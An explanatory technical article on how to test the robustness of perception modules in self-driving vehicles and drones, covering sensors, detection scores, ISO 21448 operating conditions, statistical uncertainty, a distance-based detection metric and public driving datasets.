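# Testing the robustness of perception in drones and self-driving vehicles

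## How vehicles and drones perceive, and what robustness means

A self-driving vehicle or autonomous drone steers using a description of its surroundings, which software called the perception module rebuilds from sensor data many times a second. The module takes in camera images, laser range measurements and radar echoes. It outputs a list of objects with their positions, the signs and lane markings around the vehicle, and the free space the vehicle can move into. Developers train most perception modules on recorded, labelled data and then usually test them on more data of the same kind. Robustness is how well a module performs in conditions that differ from those of training or the standard test, such as a foreign city, an overturned lorry, fog or a dirty lens.

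### From sensor to brake

A car is travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) when a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead. The camera records an image where she fills a few dozen columns of pixels. The lidar, a scanning laser, picks up scattered points from her coat, and the radar picks up one or two echoes, each with a measured speed. A detector turns these data into a box labelled "pedestrian", 30 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0.8. A tracker links that box to boxes from earlier frames, so that the software represents her as one person with a direction and a speed rather than as a new person in every frame. The prediction stage extends her path by a few seconds. The planning stage compares it with the car's path and selects braking, and the control stage converts that into commands to the brakes.

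All of this has a deadline. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, work from the US standards institute NIST, compute the stopping distance in metres as

$$sd = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction of the road. At 30 mph, with a one-second reaction and dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75), the car needs 25.8 metres. On wet asphalt with *f* = 0.25 it needs 50.7. So the rain that makes the pedestrian harder to detect also roughly doubles the distance at which the detector has to find her.

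Errors made early in processing can affect later stages. For example, a biased estimate of the car's own position can disrupt map alignment, lane assignment and trajectory planning at once, according to *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* (Viktor, 2026), a systematic review of vehicle sensors.

### What each sensor measures, and what disturbs it

A camera measures the brightness and colour of incoming light. It has the finest resolution of the three main sensors and is well suited to reading signs, but it does not measure distance. The software has to infer distance from geometry or the apparent size of objects. A camera also depends on light from outside, so darkness and glare degrade its images. A single water drop on the lens can blot out or distort much of the picture.

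Lidar sends out laser light and usually times the reflections to measure distances accurately by day or night, producing a cloud of points. The cars that recorded nuScenes, a widely used set of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, carried a lidar accurate to about 2 centimetres at ranges up to 70 metres. The points thin out quickly with distance. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, counted up to 12,000 points on an object 3 metres away and no more than about 100 at 80 metres. Fog, rain and snow scatter the beam, and surfaces that absorb the light reflect little of it.

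Radar does the same with radio waves, typically around 77 GHz, and also uses the Doppler shift of the echo to measure how fast an object approaches or recedes. It reaches further than lidar and needs no light. Its returns are very sparse (at most ten or so per object at 50 metres in nuScenes), which makes shapes hard to tell apart. Echoes that bounce off walls or guard rails can also produce ghost objects.

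Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021) report in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* that a 77 GHz radar signal loses about 10 decibels per kilometre in heavy rain (25 mm an hour), and a common lidar wavelength loses about 35 at similar visibility. Over 200 metres, that leaves 63% of the radar's power and 20% of the lidar's. They also describe fog-chamber tests in which the lidar, with visibility down to 17 metres, detected a human figure only from 13 metres away, and then with very few points. A car at 30 mph needs about twice that distance to stop, even on dry asphalt. *Towards Deep Radar Perception for Autonomous Driving* cites an estimate that rain can also shorten radar's range, by up to 45% at 150 mm an hour, though that rate is three times the threshold for violent rain.

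Outdoor measurements cast doubt on whether weather conditions alone can predict how much a sensor's performance will drop. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, pointed all three sensors at fixed targets in a field for two years, surrounded by weather instruments. On the rainy day they analysed, radar behaved fairly predictably. Its echo fell by about 0.16 decibels for every extra millimetre of rain per hour, so 20 mm an hour roughly halves it. The camera was less predictable. During a long, light rain of under 7 mm an hour, droplets on the window of its housing at times reduced sharpness more than a much heavier downpour had earlier that day. The lidar's reflections grew weaker in the downpour, but the number of points on the target rose, possibly because the wet surface scattered more light. *Multimodal Sensor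 Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites controlled experiments in which rain of 45 mm an hour cut valid lidar points by 45%. Both lidar results can be right, since the effect of rain depends on the device, the target and which surfaces are wet.

Because the sensors fail in different ways, most designs combine them, which engineers call sensor fusion. This helps less if the sensors share a calibration, processor or power supply, because a single fault can then affect them all. Fusion also introduces new faults. For example, if the camera's clock runs a tenth of a second behind the lidar's, a cyclist crossing at 5 m/s appears in two places half a metre apart.

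### The tasks

Perception consists of several tasks that need separate tests. 2D detection outputs a rectangle in the image with a class and a confidence. 3D detection outputs a box in space with a centre, a length, width and height, and a heading, which a planner needs to keep clear of the object. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel or lidar point, so it can mark out things that fit badly in a box, such as road surface or vegetation. Tracking keeps the identity of each object over time. Sign recognition involves finding the sign and naming its type, and the second step can fail even when the first succeeds, as when a detector correctly boxes an 80 limit sign but the classifier labels it as 50. Lane detection outputs lines or curves, so it can't be evaluated with box scores.

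### How a score comes about

To score a detector, a tester compares its boxes with the ground truth, meaning the labels or reference measurements taken as correct. The usual test of a match is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the labelled box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far right. They share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. KITTI, an older driving benchmark, requires an IoU of 0.5 for pedestrians and 0.7 for cars, so this box would count as a correct detection, but the same overlap on a car would count as an error.

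Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Both depend on how confident a box must be before it counts. Take a test with four real pedestrians and a detector that outputs five boxes, sorted here by confidence:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
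| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

At a cut-off of 0.8, the detector raises no false alarms but misses two of the four pedestrians. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 lets it find a third pedestrian but adds one false alarm. Average precision (AP) summarizes performance across all cut-offs as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each pedestrian found raises recall by 0.25, and this gain is multiplied by the precision at that point. The pedestrian who is never found adds nothing, so AP is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

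AP uses confidence only to rank the boxes. If fog halved every confidence in the table, AP would still be 0.69, but a car that acts only on boxes with confidence above 0.5 would no longer react to anyone.

The same position error lowers the IoU of a 3D box more for a small object than for a large one. If a pedestrian occupies a 0.6-metre square on the ground and a detector places her 0.6 metres to one side, the IoU is zero, as if the detector had missed her. The same error along the length of a 4.5-metre car still gives 0.76. Caesar and colleagues therefore match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground. They compute AP at four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres), exclude the noisy region where precision or recall is below 10%, and average over the limits and ten classes.

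That measures whether the detector finds things. A planner also has to know how large they are and where they are going, and for this the nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds five errors, computed on the boxes that match within 2 metres:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1, e_i)\big)\Big]$$

Two detectors from the 2019 paper show what this adds. PointPillars works from lidar, MonoDIS from single camera images.

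| | PointPillars | MonoDIS |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Position error (m) | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Size error (1 − IoU of aligned boxes) | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Heading error (radians) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Velocity error (m/s) | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Attribute error (e.g. sitting or standing) | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| NDS | 0.453 | 0.384 |

PointPillars and MonoDIS tie on mAP. The gap in NDS comes mostly from velocity, where MonoDIS, the camera detector, scores zero because its error exceeds 1 m/s. Any error above that limit scores the same, whether it is 1.55 m/s or 15 m/s. Despite the tie in mAP, the detectors differ widely by class. PointPillars reached an AP of 59.7% on pedestrians against 37.0% for MonoDIS, but only 1.1% on bicycles against 24.5%. Neither score accounts for where an object is relative to the car's path, so within the evaluated range, a missed pedestrian on the far pavement counts as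 much as one in the lane.

### Four sources of change

A claim that a module is robust means little until it names the change. It helps to sort changes by where they arise.

The scene can change with the country, the side of the road people drive on, the density of traffic, roadworks, or a parked van that hides half a cyclist. The object or sign can differ from the training examples, as with a trailer carrying a boat or a faded stop sign. This can happen even with a large dataset, since in nuScenes the most common class has about 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest. Darkness, low sun, rain, fog or snow can change the environment between the sensor and the object. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* that KITTI consists mainly of clear-weather scenes, so a high score there is weak evidence of how well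 a system performs in these conditions.

Finally, the sensor can change. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists causes in the hardware (dead pixels, a weakening laser), calibration, the sensor's software and the surroundings, as well as combinations of these. It uses "fault" more broadly than ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctions, whose strict definition includes a knocked camera mount but not fog. Fog falls under ISO 21448, which covers equipment that works as designed but still performs inadequately.

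The sorting is untidy in practice because a single shower wets the road, the pedestrian's coat and the lens, and fills the air with drops. The sorting is still worth doing because, as Viktor argues, a hard scene and a failing sensor can produce the same symptom but call for different responses. Slowing down may be enough in heavy rain, but mud on a camera will still be there when the rain stops.

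Ordinary variation also differs from deliberate attack, in which someone designs an input to make the module fail. *RESBev* (2026), a paper on camera-based perception, separates crafted perturbations from fog, snow, crashed cameras and lost frames. Vassilev and colleagues include both kinds of problem in their simulated stop-sign tests: a bush or a pole in front of the sign, and graffiti and a patch computed to degrade recognition. Both kinds alter the pixels the detector receives, but testing them supports different conclusions. The failure rate over a fair sample of rainy days estimates how often rain will cause trouble. A successful patch proves that a failing input exists and that somebody can find it, but it doesn't show how often one will occur by chance. A good score in the rain also doesn't show that the module can withstand the patch.

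### The view from a drone

A drone's camera looks down from a height, so people can appear much smaller in its images than in a car's. At 20 metres, a pedestrian half a metre wide spans about 29 pixels in a front camera of the nuScenes cars. From a drone 100 metres up, with a camera 4,000 pixels wide and an 80-degree view, the same pedestrian spans about 12 pixels, or about 4 if the software first shrinks the image to 1,280 pixels wide to reduce computation. The drone's camera also moves more. A multirotor tilts to accelerate, and if the software does not correct for a 5-degree tilt at that height, it places a person directly below almost 9 metres from their true position. Rotor vibration blurs the image. The weight of sensors and the power used for computing both shorten the flight, so a small drone can rarely carry a car's set of lidar, radars and processors as backup. Turbulent air also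 bends and spreads an airborne lidar's beam, a disturbance that Zhang and colleagues include but road tests rarely consider.

### The module and the whole vehicle

The tests so far in this section are module-level tests, which score the output of perception alone on recorded data. They are cheap and repeatable, and they can compare two detectors on exactly the same frames. But the recording does not change in response to the detector's output. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the next frame is still the one the original driver's car recorded, whether or not the car under test would have braked.

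Whether a miss matters depends on factors that the score leaves out, such as timing and distance. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 20 frames out of 400, a recall of 95%. If the misses are scattered, the tracker can bridge them. If they are consecutive, at 20 frames a second, the car fails to detect her for one second, during which it travels 13 metres. For this reason, Caesar and colleagues proposed a tracking measure, the longest gap in a track. This helps, but the danger also depends on distance, since a one-second gap is harmless at 80 metres and may be fatal at 25.

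In a closed-loop test, the system's own actions change what it senses next. These tests can take place in simulation, on a test track (where the European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP works) or on the road. Some set-ups combine these forms. Zhang and colleagues describe one in which real cameras film a simulated scene and the system's decisions feed back into the simulation. In that set-up, the share of missed objects rose by up to 40% at night or in fog. According to Vassilev and colleagues, testers usually start with components and then test the full system. They call good perception necessary for a safe outcome, but planning and decision-making still have to follow. Full-system tests cover far fewer situations because each run takes time and sometimes a real car. Their results are also harder to interpret, because when the car hits the dummy, an engineer still has to work out whether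 the detector missed it, the tracker dropped it or the planner braked too late.

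## Fixing the conditions, the score and the threshold before testing

A test on recorded data is easy to repeat, so testers can keep changing the score, the confidence cut-off or the selection of frames until the result looks good. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because each change can seem reasonable at the time. Testers can prevent it by writing down, before the first run, which conditions the claim should cover, how to score it, which threshold applies and how much data the claim needs.

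### The operating conditions and what can go wrong in them

For road vehicles, the main reference is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448. ISO lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as one cause of hazardous behaviour. The manufacturer first states the operating conditions, which ISO calls the operational design domain. They include the surroundings, such as roads and weather, and the vehicle's state, such as its speed and sensor capabilities.

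The claim that a system "works in rain" is too vague to test. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), provides a hierarchy of headings for describing the conditions, including road types, junctions, weather, illumination and traffic. A hypothetical city shuttle might be limited to streets with a 50 km/h speed limit, daylight or street lighting, rain up to 10 mm an hour, visibility of at least 150 metres, and no snow. A tester can check a recording against each of these limits, but the list may still omit something relevant. Smith and colleagues found that the rain rate was a poor guide to how badly droplets blurred their camera, so the state of the lens needs its own entry.

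The next step is to list the conditions that could cause a failure within those limits. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake, and it exposes the system's poor accuracy. The weakness can also lie in the specification. If the specification leaves out an unusual sign, a test built from it won't include that sign either.

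For the shuttle, part of the list might look like this:

| Triggering condition | Perception error | Possible behaviour | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun straight ahead | Misses a pedestrian in the glare | Brakes late or not at all | Recall by distance, with the sun in view |
| Drops on the lens after light rain | Places a cyclist in the wrong lane | Passes too close | Position error, with a wet lens |
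| Parked van hiding half a child | Detects the child only once fully visible | Brakes late | Time from first visibility to detection |
| Life-size person on a bus advertisement | Reports a pedestrian | Brakes hard in traffic | False alarms per hour |

The last row is a reminder that recall alone is not enough, because a detector that reports pedestrians everywhere has perfect recall.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the same order of work: operating conditions, triggering conditions, scenarios, then concrete tests. *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2025) works through a case in which a car with lidar meets a cyclist on a narrow country road in daylight, with both fog and rain. Five such conditions, each present or absent, make 32 combinations, so the tester has to choose among them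 and record why.

Even a careful list contains only the conditions somebody thought of, so a good score is evidence about just those conditions. ISO therefore treats known and unknown scenarios in separate clauses. Its standard excludes deliberate attacks and applies to series-production road vehicles, so a drone developer can borrow the method but can't claim to comply. The standard may change, as ISO had a second edition at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

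Finally, the tester needs to know what result would be good enough. ISO distinguishes an acceptance criterion, which expresses how much risk is tolerable, from a validation target, which is a test result that supports the claim of meeting the criterion. The criterion might be a maximum accident rate per kilometre, derived from traffic statistics, and the target might be an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Neither is a perception score, so getting from an accident rate to a threshold such as "recall of at least 97%" requires an estimate of how often a missed object leads to a crash. That also depends on the tracker, the speed and the brakes.

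### Choosing the score

Most robustness scores compare results on the original data with results on altered copies, which testers usually make at several strengths, or severities. Let $S_0$ be the clean score, $S_k$ the score at severity $k$, and $\bar S$ the mean over the $K$ severities. The relative drop and the resilience rate are

$$\text{drop} = \frac{S_0 - \bar S}{S_0}, \qquad \text{resilience rate} = \frac{\bar S}{S_0} = 1 - \text{drop}.$$

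The relative drop in score and the fraction of the score retained add up to one, so reporting both gives no more information than reporting either. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), an audit of person detection from drones, uses the relative drop because its two datasets differ in difficulty.

Mean corruption error, which comes from image classification, compares a model with a fixed baseline model instead of with its own clean score. For a corruption $c$, such as fog, with scores in percent and $B_{c,k}$ as the baseline's score,

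$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_k (100 - S_{c,k})}{\sum_k (100 - B_{c,k})},$$

and the mean over all corruptions is the mCE. A value below 1 means fewer errors than the baseline.

Here is an invented example with one corruption, where the score is recall in percent:

| | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Mean of the three | Relative drop | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
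| Detector A | 60 | 54 | 42 | 24 | 40 | 33% | 0.86 |
| Detector B | 45 | 42 | 38 | 28 | 36 | 20% | 0.91 |
| Baseline | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 40% | 1.00 |

Out of 1,000 pedestrians spread evenly over the three severities, A finds 400 and B finds 360, yet B is the more robust detector when judged by relative drop. B's relative drop is smaller mainly because B started from a lower score. A detector that finds 1% of pedestrians in every condition has a relative drop of zero.

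Corruption error ranks A first, which matches the number of people found. However, changing the baseline can change how it ranks two detectors. Suppose the baseline misses 40% of pedestrians in rain and 90% at night. Missing ten more pedestrians in every hundred raises a detector's corruption error by 0.25 in rain but only 0.11 at night, so the average gives more weight to conditions in which the baseline did well.

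The mean over severities also hides that A is well ahead of B at severity 1 but behind it at severity 3, where A finds 24% of pedestrians and B finds 28%. A is the better choice if the shuttle must stop operating before conditions reach severity 3. If it has to keep going, the tester should look at the severity 3 column first. The mean also gives each severity the same weight, although light rain is far more common than a cloudburst. Weighting by frequency would correct this, but the rare conditions in which the detector is most likely to fail would then barely affect the score.

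Averages cause the same problem later in the processing chain. *When and How Severely* (2026) describes tests of a driving planner under sensor noise. A single noise limit for all situations was stricter than necessary in four of the six scenarios. Two kinds of noise could also produce the same mean error in the planned path but different risks, if failures under one were concentrated in the highest severity bands.

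It is safest to publish the clean score and the score at each severity, showing precision next to recall, with any summary figure as a supplement. A table of these scores also lets readers apply their own limits, which they cannot do with a single mean.

### Freezing the threshold

Before the test, somebody has to choose the confidence cut-off above which the vehicle acts on a box. One common rule chooses the cut-off that gives the highest F1 on clean validation data, which the tester keeps separate from the test data. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

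$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the five boxes and four pedestrians in the previous section's example, F1 is 0.67 at a cut-off of 0.8, 0.75 at 0.5 and 0.67 at 0.2, so a rule that picks the highest F1 selects 0.5. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which suits a benchmark better than a braking system, so a manufacturer may prefer a rule that penalizes misses more. Whatever the rule, the tester sets a frozen threshold once and keeps it for every condition.

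In the earlier fog example, where every confidence halves, recall at this threshold falls to zero. A tester who retunes the threshold on the foggy data will choose about 0.25, recover the original precision and recall of 75%, and report that fog has no effect. That result would apply only to a car whose software recognizes fog and switches to a threshold chosen using labelled foggy images. Tuning on the same frames that are used for scoring inflates the result further, because the threshold also fits chance features of that sample.

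Vinaykumar and Kamasani freeze their thresholds for this reason, and pair the main results with mAP, which covers all cut-offs. Reporting both helps diagnose a failure. If recall collapses but AP holds, as in the fog example, adjusting the confidences might recover the missed detections. If AP falls along with recall, lowering the threshold won't recover the missed pedestrians.

Some systems change their threshold while driving, so the switching rule needs testing too. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) sets out a procedure for lidar detectors. The tester takes a threshold chosen in one condition and checks whether detections of enough cars still reach the motion planner in another. If the data show that they do, with a stated probability of error, the threshold carries over. If the data show that they don't, the supplier can select a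 second threshold, but the vehicle then needs a signal while driving that shows which condition it is in. Alternatively, the supplier can look for one threshold that passes in all the conditions, or the manufacturer can narrow the operating conditions. If the data support neither conclusion, the result is "not determined", and the tester usually records more data. Many pass-or-fail tests lack this third outcome, so a tester can easily mistake too little data for a pass.

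The scoring software, like the threshold, should be chosen before testing. Scoring programs can differ in the IoU they require and in how they treat distant objects, partly hidden objects and two boxes on one person. Vinaykumar and Kamasani convert all their detectors' output to a common format and score it with one program, which accepts a box at an IoU of 0.5 and allows one box per person. They argue that figures from different vendors' own evaluation code are not comparable, and that a buyer cannot tell that they aren't.

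### How much data is enough

A recall of 45% on a hundred images could easily have been 40% or 50% on another hundred. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty from the test set. The computer draws images at random from the set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new set of the same size, in which some images appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the score on the new set, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

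Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested one detector on artificially darkened images from two datasets. Recall was 45.1% on the first, which had 101 images, with an interval from 36.5% to 54.0%, and 41.9% on the second, which had 862 images, with an interval from 38.9% to 45.2%. With about 8.5 times as many images, the second interval was a little over a third as wide, roughly as expected. The width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving an interval takes about four times the data.

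To compare two detectors, the tester should compute the difference between their scores on each redrawn set, because both are tested on the same easy and hard images. The detectors' separate intervals can overlap even when one outperforms the other on nearly every redrawn set.

The bootstrap assumes that the images are independent, which video frames are not. Consecutive frames show the same pedestrian in the same coat a twentieth of a second apart, and a detector that misses her in one will probably miss her in the next. If each encounter has *m* frames, and the results of two frames from the same encounter have a correlation of $\rho$, then *n* frames are worth only about

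$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 300 encounters of 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 frames are worth about 600. The simplest cure is to redraw whole encounters instead of frames.

Near-duplicates distort test results more when one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, because the detector then gets credit for recognizing a scene it has already seen. Vinaykumar and Kamasani group related frames in their video dataset and assign each group entirely to training, validation or testing. But their bootstrap draws single images rather than whole groups, so the intervals for that dataset are probably too narrow.

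Results also vary by chance because training starts from random numbers, set by a value called the seed, and a different seed produces a slightly different detector from the same data. *AegisBench* tested three versions of one detector, each trained with a different seed. They found between 87.4% and 89.1% of people in clean images, and between 18.4% and 23.4% in mildly darkened ones. On the darkened images, the best result lies outside the bootstrap interval of the worst (15.7% to 21.2%). Showing that one design or training method is more robust than another therefore requires several seeds, but a claim about the particular software version installed in a vehicle does not, because that version has only one set of weights.

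The bootstrap doesn't give a useful interval when there are no failures. If a detector finds every pedestrian in the test set, it also finds every pedestrian in every redrawn set, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The rule of three covers this case. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent encounters is $(1-p)^n$, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 300 encounters without a miss are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of about 1%.

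The same arithmetic applies to ISO's endurance run. If the acceptance criterion allows one hazardous event in 10,000 hours, the vehicle has to drive about 30,000 hours without one. The hours or encounters must also be independent and come from the intended operating conditions. Three hundred test runs with the same dummy on one wet afternoon mostly measure how the detector handles that dummy in those conditions.

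Testing more conditions requires more data for each one. If a detector falls just short of the target in all 20 conditions tested, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the tester can expect one wrong pass. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* divides the permitted error for a common threshold by the number of conditions. With five conditions and a total permitted error of 5%, each condition gets 1%, and the tester needs about 460 encounters without a miss per condition, rather than 300, to support a 1% miss rate.

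### Measuring how far away detection stays reliable

Recall over a whole dataset counts pedestrians at 15 metres together with those at 150, but a car that needs 50 metres to stop must detect them at least that far away. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, at the computer-vision conference CVPR) proposes a score in metres, defined as the farthest distance at which a detector's output meets the required quality sufficiently often.

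The data came from the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track with towers that produce artificial rain. A car drove towards a red saloon and a dummy pedestrian, recording 1,231 camera images at distances from 4 to 250 metres in clear daylight, rainy daylight, rain at night and rain at night under streetlights. Position measurements supplied the true distances, and people drew the boxes and outlines by hand. The rainfall rate is uncertain because the main text gives 64 mm an hour and the supplement gives 20 and 40.

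The calculation then goes as follows:

1. In each image, take the detector's most confident box for the target's class and multiply its IoU by its confidence. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 gets a quality *y* of 0.72.
2. Plot *y* against distance and fit a smooth curve $\mu(x)$ through the points, which gives the average quality at each distance *x*.
3. Find the distances at which the scatter around the curve changes, using a statistical test. Split the range there, repeat the test on each part, and compute the standard deviation $\sigma$ for each final segment.
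4. Assume that *y* follows a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and compute the probability that it exceeds a required quality $y_{\min}$.
5. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is the largest distance at which this probability is above a required level $p_{\min}$:

$$\text{PCD} = \max\{x : P(y > y_{\min}) > p_{\min}\}$$

Suppose a detector's average quality is 0.62 at 60 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.53 at 90 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Its chance of exceeding a quality of 0.5 is 88% at 60 metres and 56% at 90. The detector passes at both distances if the tester requires a 50% chance, but only at 60 metres if the tester requires 80%. To avoid depending on one choice of thresholds, Jiang and colleagues average the PCD over a range of quality and probability thresholds and call the result aPCD.

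They applied it to five object detectors and five segmentation models. All were general-purpose models that received no extra training on the track images. These are the aPCD values for the detectors, in metres:

| | Car, clear day | Car, rainy day | Car, rainy night | Pedestrian, clear day | Pedestrian, rainy day | Pedestrian, rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.6 |
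| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 22.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 20.8 | 10.1 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 |

For the car, the best and worst detectors in clear daylight swapped places on a rainy night. Much of this also showed up in conventional scores, and models with a long aPCD did well on those scores in 11 of the 16 experiments (four conditions, two targets, two tasks). The disagreements matter more to a tester who has to pick one model. On the rainy night, DyHead had a higher AP for the car than GLIP at an IoU of 0.5 (36.2% against 28.8%), but GLIP's aPCD was nearly 16 metres longer.

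Because aPCD is measured in metres, it can be compared with stopping distance, which at 30 mph was about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. The longest aPCD for the pedestrian in the rainy conditions was GLIP's 34.5 metres, less than the wet stopping distance. The comparison is rough, because aPCD averages over lenient and strict cut-offs, and a production car would use models trained for the road and usually more than one sensor.

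The choice of $p_{\min}$ also needs care, because it determines how scatter in detection quality affects the PCD. At 0.5, the value Jiang and colleagues use in their main illustration, scatter has no effect, because a normal distribution exceeds its mean half the time. Below 0.5, more scatter makes the PCD longer. If $y_{\min}$ is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a detector needs an average quality of 0.76 to pass at a $p_{\min}$ of 0.9, but only about 0.40 to pass at 0.3. Jiang and colleagues suggest values of 0.1 to 0.3 for emergency braking, since an early, uncertain detection may be worth more than a late, certain one. That is a reasonable argument for a low quality requirement, but a weaker one for a low $p_{\min}$, which gives an erratic detector a longer PCD. The formula also takes the largest distance at which the detector passes, even if it fails at some nearer distance.

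Because calculating PCD involves multiplying by confidence, a model whose confidences are all half as high as another's will have a shorter PCD even when their boxes are identical. This is appropriate for a single system with a frozen threshold, because the vehicle acts on confidence. In a comparison of models from different developers, however, PCD partly measures how each developer scaled the confidences. PCD also counts only the most confident box, so any further false alarms in the image do not affect it.

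The sample is small as well. Each combination of target and condition has 230 to 354 images, all showing the same car or the same dummy, and the results tables give no intervals. Some values are odd. GLIP's aPCD for the pedestrian was longer in daytime rain than in clear weather, and all five detectors had a shorter aPCD for the pedestrian under streetlights than without them. Lighting from above may have made the dummy harder to see, but the dummy also wore a plastic poncho that had produced a halo and made it more visible in pilot tests. With only one dummy in one poncho, nobody can tell whether the result would hold for a person in a dark coat.

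## Choosing real road data that covers the intended conditions

Once the operating conditions are on paper, the tester needs recordings that contain them. The cheapest source is data that somebody else has already collected and labelled. Four public datasets are in wide use for roads:

| | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo Open | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Karlsruhe | Boston, Singapore | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | New York, San Francisco Bay Area, other US regions |
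| Amount | 22 scenes, 1.5 hours | 1,000 scenes, 5.5 hours | 1,150 scenes, 6.4 hours | 100,000 videos, about 1,100 hours |
| Sensors | Front cameras, 1 lidar | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | 1 camera |
| Night | None | 11.6% of labelled frames | 10.2% of training and validation scenes | 40% of images with boxes |
| Bad weather | None | Rain in 19.4% of labelled frames | No count | Fog, rain or snow in 10% of images with pixel labels |
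| Labels | 3D boxes, front view only | 3D boxes, 23 classes | 3D boxes in 4 classes, 2D boxes in 3 | 2D boxes, lanes, drivable area; pixel labels on 10,000 images |

The nuScenes figures come from Caesar and colleagues. The figures for the first release of Waymo Open come from *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), and most of the BDD100K column comes from *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018). The KITTI column relies on a comparison table by Caesar and colleagues, and second-hand tables like this need checking against the dataset files. For example, Caesar and colleagues report 200,000 3D boxes in KITTI, while Sun and colleagues report 80,000. Caesar and colleagues also list Waymo Open as containing rain, but *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) says it has no bad weather. Sun and colleagues,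 who built Waymo Open, give no weather counts.

Hours of driving are a poor measure of variety. nuScenes and Waymo Open are about equally long, but Sun and colleagues calculated that the area within 75 metres of the cars' routes is 5 square kilometres for nuScenes and 76 for Waymo Open. BDD100K has far more hours and places than either, because tens of thousands of drivers uploaded the videos. However, most of its labels cover only one frame per video, and without lidar it has no 3D boxes, so testers can't use it to check whether a detector places a pedestrian at the right distance.

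The share of night images in a dataset can also depend on the task. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, report that 40% of BDD100K's images with bounding boxes show night scenes, but only 3% of those with pixel labels do. Someone testing segmentation who relied on the 40% figure would expect 4,000 night images but find 345.

People also choose which scenes go into each dataset. Caesar and colleagues picked the 1,000 scenes in nuScenes by hand from 15 hours of driving, looking for junctions, roadworks, jaywalkers and rare vehicles. This makes nuScenes good for finding failures, but the failure rate per scene is a poor guide to the rate per hour of ordinary driving. The cars also averaged only 16 km/h, and the free licence covers only non-commercial research.

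Companies can collect far more driving data than public datasets contain. *STELLAR* (2026) describes training on over 50 million driving examples, while Waymo Open has 230,000 labelled lidar frames. But a larger dataset fills a gap only if it includes drives in the missing conditions.

### Datasets made for bad weather

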